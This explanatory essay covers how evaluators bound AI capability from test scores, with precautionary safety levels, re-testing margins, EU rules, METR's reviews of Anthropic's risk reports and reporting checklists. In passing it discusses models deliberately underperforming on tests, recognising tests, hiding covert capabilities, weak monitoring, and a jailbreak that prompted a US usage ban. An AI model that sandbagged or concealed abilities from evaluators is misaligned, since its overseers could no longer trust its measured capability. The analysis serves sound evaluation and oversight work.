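Astronomers can use geometry to calculate the chance that a planet's mass exceeds its minimum by a given factor. Evaluators have only indirect ways to bound the gap between a model's measured score and its true capability, such as looking at earlier models. If 2 of 20 earlier models had gaps of more than 20 points, one evaluator might put the chance of such a gap in a new model at 10%. Another might object that the new model can use tools much better than those 20 could. They have no agreed distribution to settle the argument, so the 10% depends on a judgement about which models are similar.

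The threshold and the score are also often different kinds of measure. A planet's mass can be compared directly with the 13-Jupiter line because both are masses, but a company's threshold is more often a description, such as meaningful help to a novice who is trying to make a biological weapon, while the score is a percentage of questions answered correctly. Someone has to decide which percentage corresponds to meaningful help. Even a perfect score shows that a model has reached the threshold only if the questions cover what novices find difficult.

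Evaluators sometimes look for an upper bound by giving a model tasks that should be easier than the dangerous one. If the model fails them all despite good elicitation, it probably can't do the dangerous one either. METR (2026) tried this in June by giving 38 of its hardest software tasks to Claude Mythos 5. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests, and METR concluded that it could not set an upper bound without developing more hard tasks.

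METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. Its results also fitted the trend of earlier models. This is reasonable evidence for a probable limit, but it is much less direct than a model's failure on every task would be.

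Anthropic has the same difficulty with its own tests. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's latest risk assessment, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning models now score too close to the maximum for the tests to measure further progress.

### Acting as if the threshold had been crossed

A developer that can't rule out a dangerous capability can take precautions anyway. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3. It designed these protections for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could give such help, but it could no longer rule it out, as it had for earlier models. The protections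 included filters for weapons-related requests and stronger security against theft of the model's weights.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which can operate a web browser and other tools. The company treated the system as having "High" capability in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

In both cases, a low or ambiguous result counted as a reason for protection. This is sensible when tests are weak, because otherwise a developer could avoid safeguards by testing badly. It also gives developers a reason to improve their tests, since they could avoid the safeguards by showing convincingly what a model cannot do.

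Other classifications have more direct support. OpenAI rated its Astra model "Critical" in cybersecurity in August 2026, and the model's successes in AISI's later tests on the Zero Energy network supported that rating. A high rating does not necessarily prevent a model's release. According to *AI #181*, an issue of Mowshowitz's newsletter, Astra was still on track for a wide release.

### Safety margins and re-testing

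A developer can also set a warning threshold below the dangerous level and test often enough to catch a model between the two. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, took this approach, measuring progress in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in training methods. A model was supposed to trigger the warning tests at a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous, and Anthropic planned to repeat the tests after every fourfold increase.

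Suppose a model falls just short of setting off the alarm. By the next test, its successor may have four times as much effective compute, but that would still have to grow by a factor of 1.5 (6 divided by 4) for the model to become dangerous. The plan therefore works if the tests measure capability accurately and nothing except effective compute changes.

Better elicitation can use up such a margin without a large training run, since most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues surveyed improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. Anthropic's 2023 policy partly allowed for this by also requiring new tests every three months. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework similarly set intervals of a sixfold increase in effective compute or three months of progress in further training.

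Anthropic now relies more on argument than on fixed multiples. It published risk reports in February and August 2026, and in each it made a case about how much danger its models posed. The August *Risk Report* (2026) also describes changes to the company's thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

The current policy is more flexible about what follows from an undecided result. In a list of criticisms reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin says that the third version of the policy drops Anthropic's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it can't provide enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Under the old commitment, an undecided result was a reason to stop. Now the outcome depends much more on how the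 company weighs its own uncertainty.

European law gives companies less discretion. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, and a voluntary code of practice sets out one way to meet them. Developers who sign the code's safety chapter commit to using at least state-of-the-art elicitation, matching the elicitation that realistic misusers could manage, and reducing the risk that a model underperforms on purpose during tests.

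The code also requires signatories to include a safety margin when they decide how much risk is acceptable, to allow for poor elicitation and for capability that a model gains after the assessment. It sets no universal figure for the margin, and one would be hard to justify because the gap between measured and actual capability varies so much between tasks and test teams.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these legal duties since August 2026. Riegler and colleagues explain that the Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, restrict the model's availability. A developer that reports a low score may therefore have to explain how it elicited the model's capabilities to a regulator that can run its own test.

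### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's August 2026 report shows how much can depend on an upper bound. In it, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer didn't intend.

Anthropic first argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the abilities a model would need to do harm unnoticed. It then addresses how likely the models are to be misaligned and whether safeguards would limit the damage. The limitations it lists include the possibilities that the models have stronger covert capabilities than it believes and that they recognise tests more often.

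Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

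Saying that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe puts an upper bound on its capability. It means that the capability stays below a dangerous level even under the conditions most favourable to causing harm, whether or not any evaluator has recreated them. Failed tests alone can't establish this. METR could not set an upper bound for Mythos 5, one of the models in the report, from its 38 tasks alone.

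Evidence that a model is weak also depends partly on its alignment, because a misaligned model might underperform on purpose. Large hidden abilities are less likely when the weakness also appears in everyday work, since the model would have to hide them consistently across a vast number of tasks. Nobody can quantify how unlikely they are, however.

If the conclusion that risk is low rests mainly on models being weak, it also loses most of its support when a more capable model is built, even if that model's training and safeguards are just as good as before.

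Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight", and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact passages. It redacted nothing, and its comments led to small changes that did not alter the conclusions.

In May, METR (2026) also found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from AI automating research and development was very low. METR judged the evidence too weak for Anthropic's confidence, which differs from judging the risk to be high.

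For the August report, METR had much more access, including extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both can be true, since an early warning is useful only if it comes before the danger. However, a company that crosses such a threshold without recognising it loses some of the time the warning was supposed to provide.

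### The cost of caution

If no low score could settle whether a model has a dangerous capability, developers could never clear a model for release. However many prompts fail, a better one might succeed, so a rule requiring proof that the capability is absent would block a small translation model as well as one that can break into company networks.

How much certainty we need depends on what each mistake would cost. Suppose a precaution costs *c* and would completely prevent a harm of size *h*, which otherwise has a probability *p*. The precaution is worthwhile on average if

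*p* > *c* / *h*

At the 7.7% from the planet example, the harm would have to be more than 13 times the cost. Nobody knows *p* for an AI model, but we can work out how large it would have to be to justify a given precaution. If the harm would cost 10,000 times as much as a filter on weapons-related requests, the filter is worthwhile at any probability above 0.01%. If withdrawing the model would cost a fifth as much as the harm, the probability has to be above 20%, so the same low score can justify adding the filter without justifying withdrawal.

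A ban can cut off more people than it targets. In June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic complied by switching off both models for all customers. Anthropic said the trigger was a jailbreak that essentially consisted of asking the model to read some software and fix its flaws. It objected that the flaws were fairly simple and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

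The government lifted the restriction on 30 June, after its own researchers tested the safeguards and judged them "extraordinarily strong". By then, customers had been without access for about three weeks, presumably including people who used the models to repair software. Riegler and colleagues argue that the dispute was really about measurement, since there was no agreed way to measure how much the jailbreak added to what other public models could do.

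Anthropic has since proposed a scale that rates jailbreaks from 0 to 4. A jailbreak gets 0 if a public tool can produce an equivalent result in a reasonable time, with an equivalent scaffold and no extra expert help. Evaluators could clear harmless models in a similar way. If a new model does worse than a public one after equally strong elicitation, releasing it probably adds little danger, even though nobody knows the upper limit of either model's capabilities. The comparison could still mislead if the new model has a much larger elicitation gap, or if its strengths lie in tasks that the comparison left out.

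### What to report with a score

Readers can't judge how far a model's capability might exceed its score unless they know how the evaluators obtained the score. Gringras and Salahshoor looked for this information in academic papers. From 112,303 records published between January 2022 and spring 2026, they identified 18,574 papers that test language models in medicine, law, programming, education or scientific reasoning.

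They compared the tested models with the best public model at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale on which GPT-5 scores 150. The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about 4 points a year.

The size of the gap is uncertain because Gringras and Salahshoor usually had to estimate when the tests took place. Only 18.4% of the full-text papers stated the date. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and used a model with a known index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Perhaps authors who are careful enough to report the date also choose better models, or perhaps the estimated dates exaggerate the gap in the other papers. In either case, the typical paper tested a model that was behind the best available.

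Gringras and Salahshoor also estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state conclusions about AI in general. When a paper reports a failure this way, readers may take a lower bound for one model, with one set of tools, as an upper bound for every model. The failure may still be real. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the tests, and they warn that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth".

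Leading journals have a similar problem. Gringras and Salahshoor cite Ko and colleagues' audit of 159 medical papers from journals in the top tenth of their field. Of these papers, 96.9% named the model version, but only 49.1% gave the exact prompt and 6.3% stated whether the model had web access. Authors tend to report what is easiest to look up and leave out details that could explain a failure.

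Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI. It covers details such as the exact model version, the reasoning setting and the scaffold. For someone who wants to compare a score with a threshold, the most important details fall under four headings:

| Heading | What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Prompts, tools, scaffold, reasoning setting, and how the grader counted attempts and refusals | Another team can repeat the test or find an obvious improvement |
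| Budget | Tokens and attempts per task, total cost, and the time and skill of the test team | Readers can compare the team with likely attackers |
| Access | Model version, safeguards on or off, and whether evaluators could see the reasoning or retrain the model | A test of the public version may miss what a thief of the weights could do |
| Date | When the tests took place | Readers know which newer methods the evaluators couldn't have tried |

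METR's (2026) summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.1 gives several of these details, which show that the assessment was brief and depended heavily on the developer. Anthropic gave METR access to the model, with its reasoning visible, for 10 business days. METR ran only a few tests of its own and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR also discloses that the work was unpaid and that Anthropic could review and edit the text.

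An evaluator who reports only that "the model scored 40%" tells readers very little. A more useful report might be: "In May 2026, the model solved 40 of 100 tasks, with one attempt at each. Its safeguards were off, and it had a command line, web search and up to 10 million tokens per attempt. Two engineers had spent three weeks improving the scaffold on separate tasks." If the threshold is 60%, the evaluator should add that the result is undecided, or give an upper limit on how far the model's capability could exceed its score, with the evidence for that limit.
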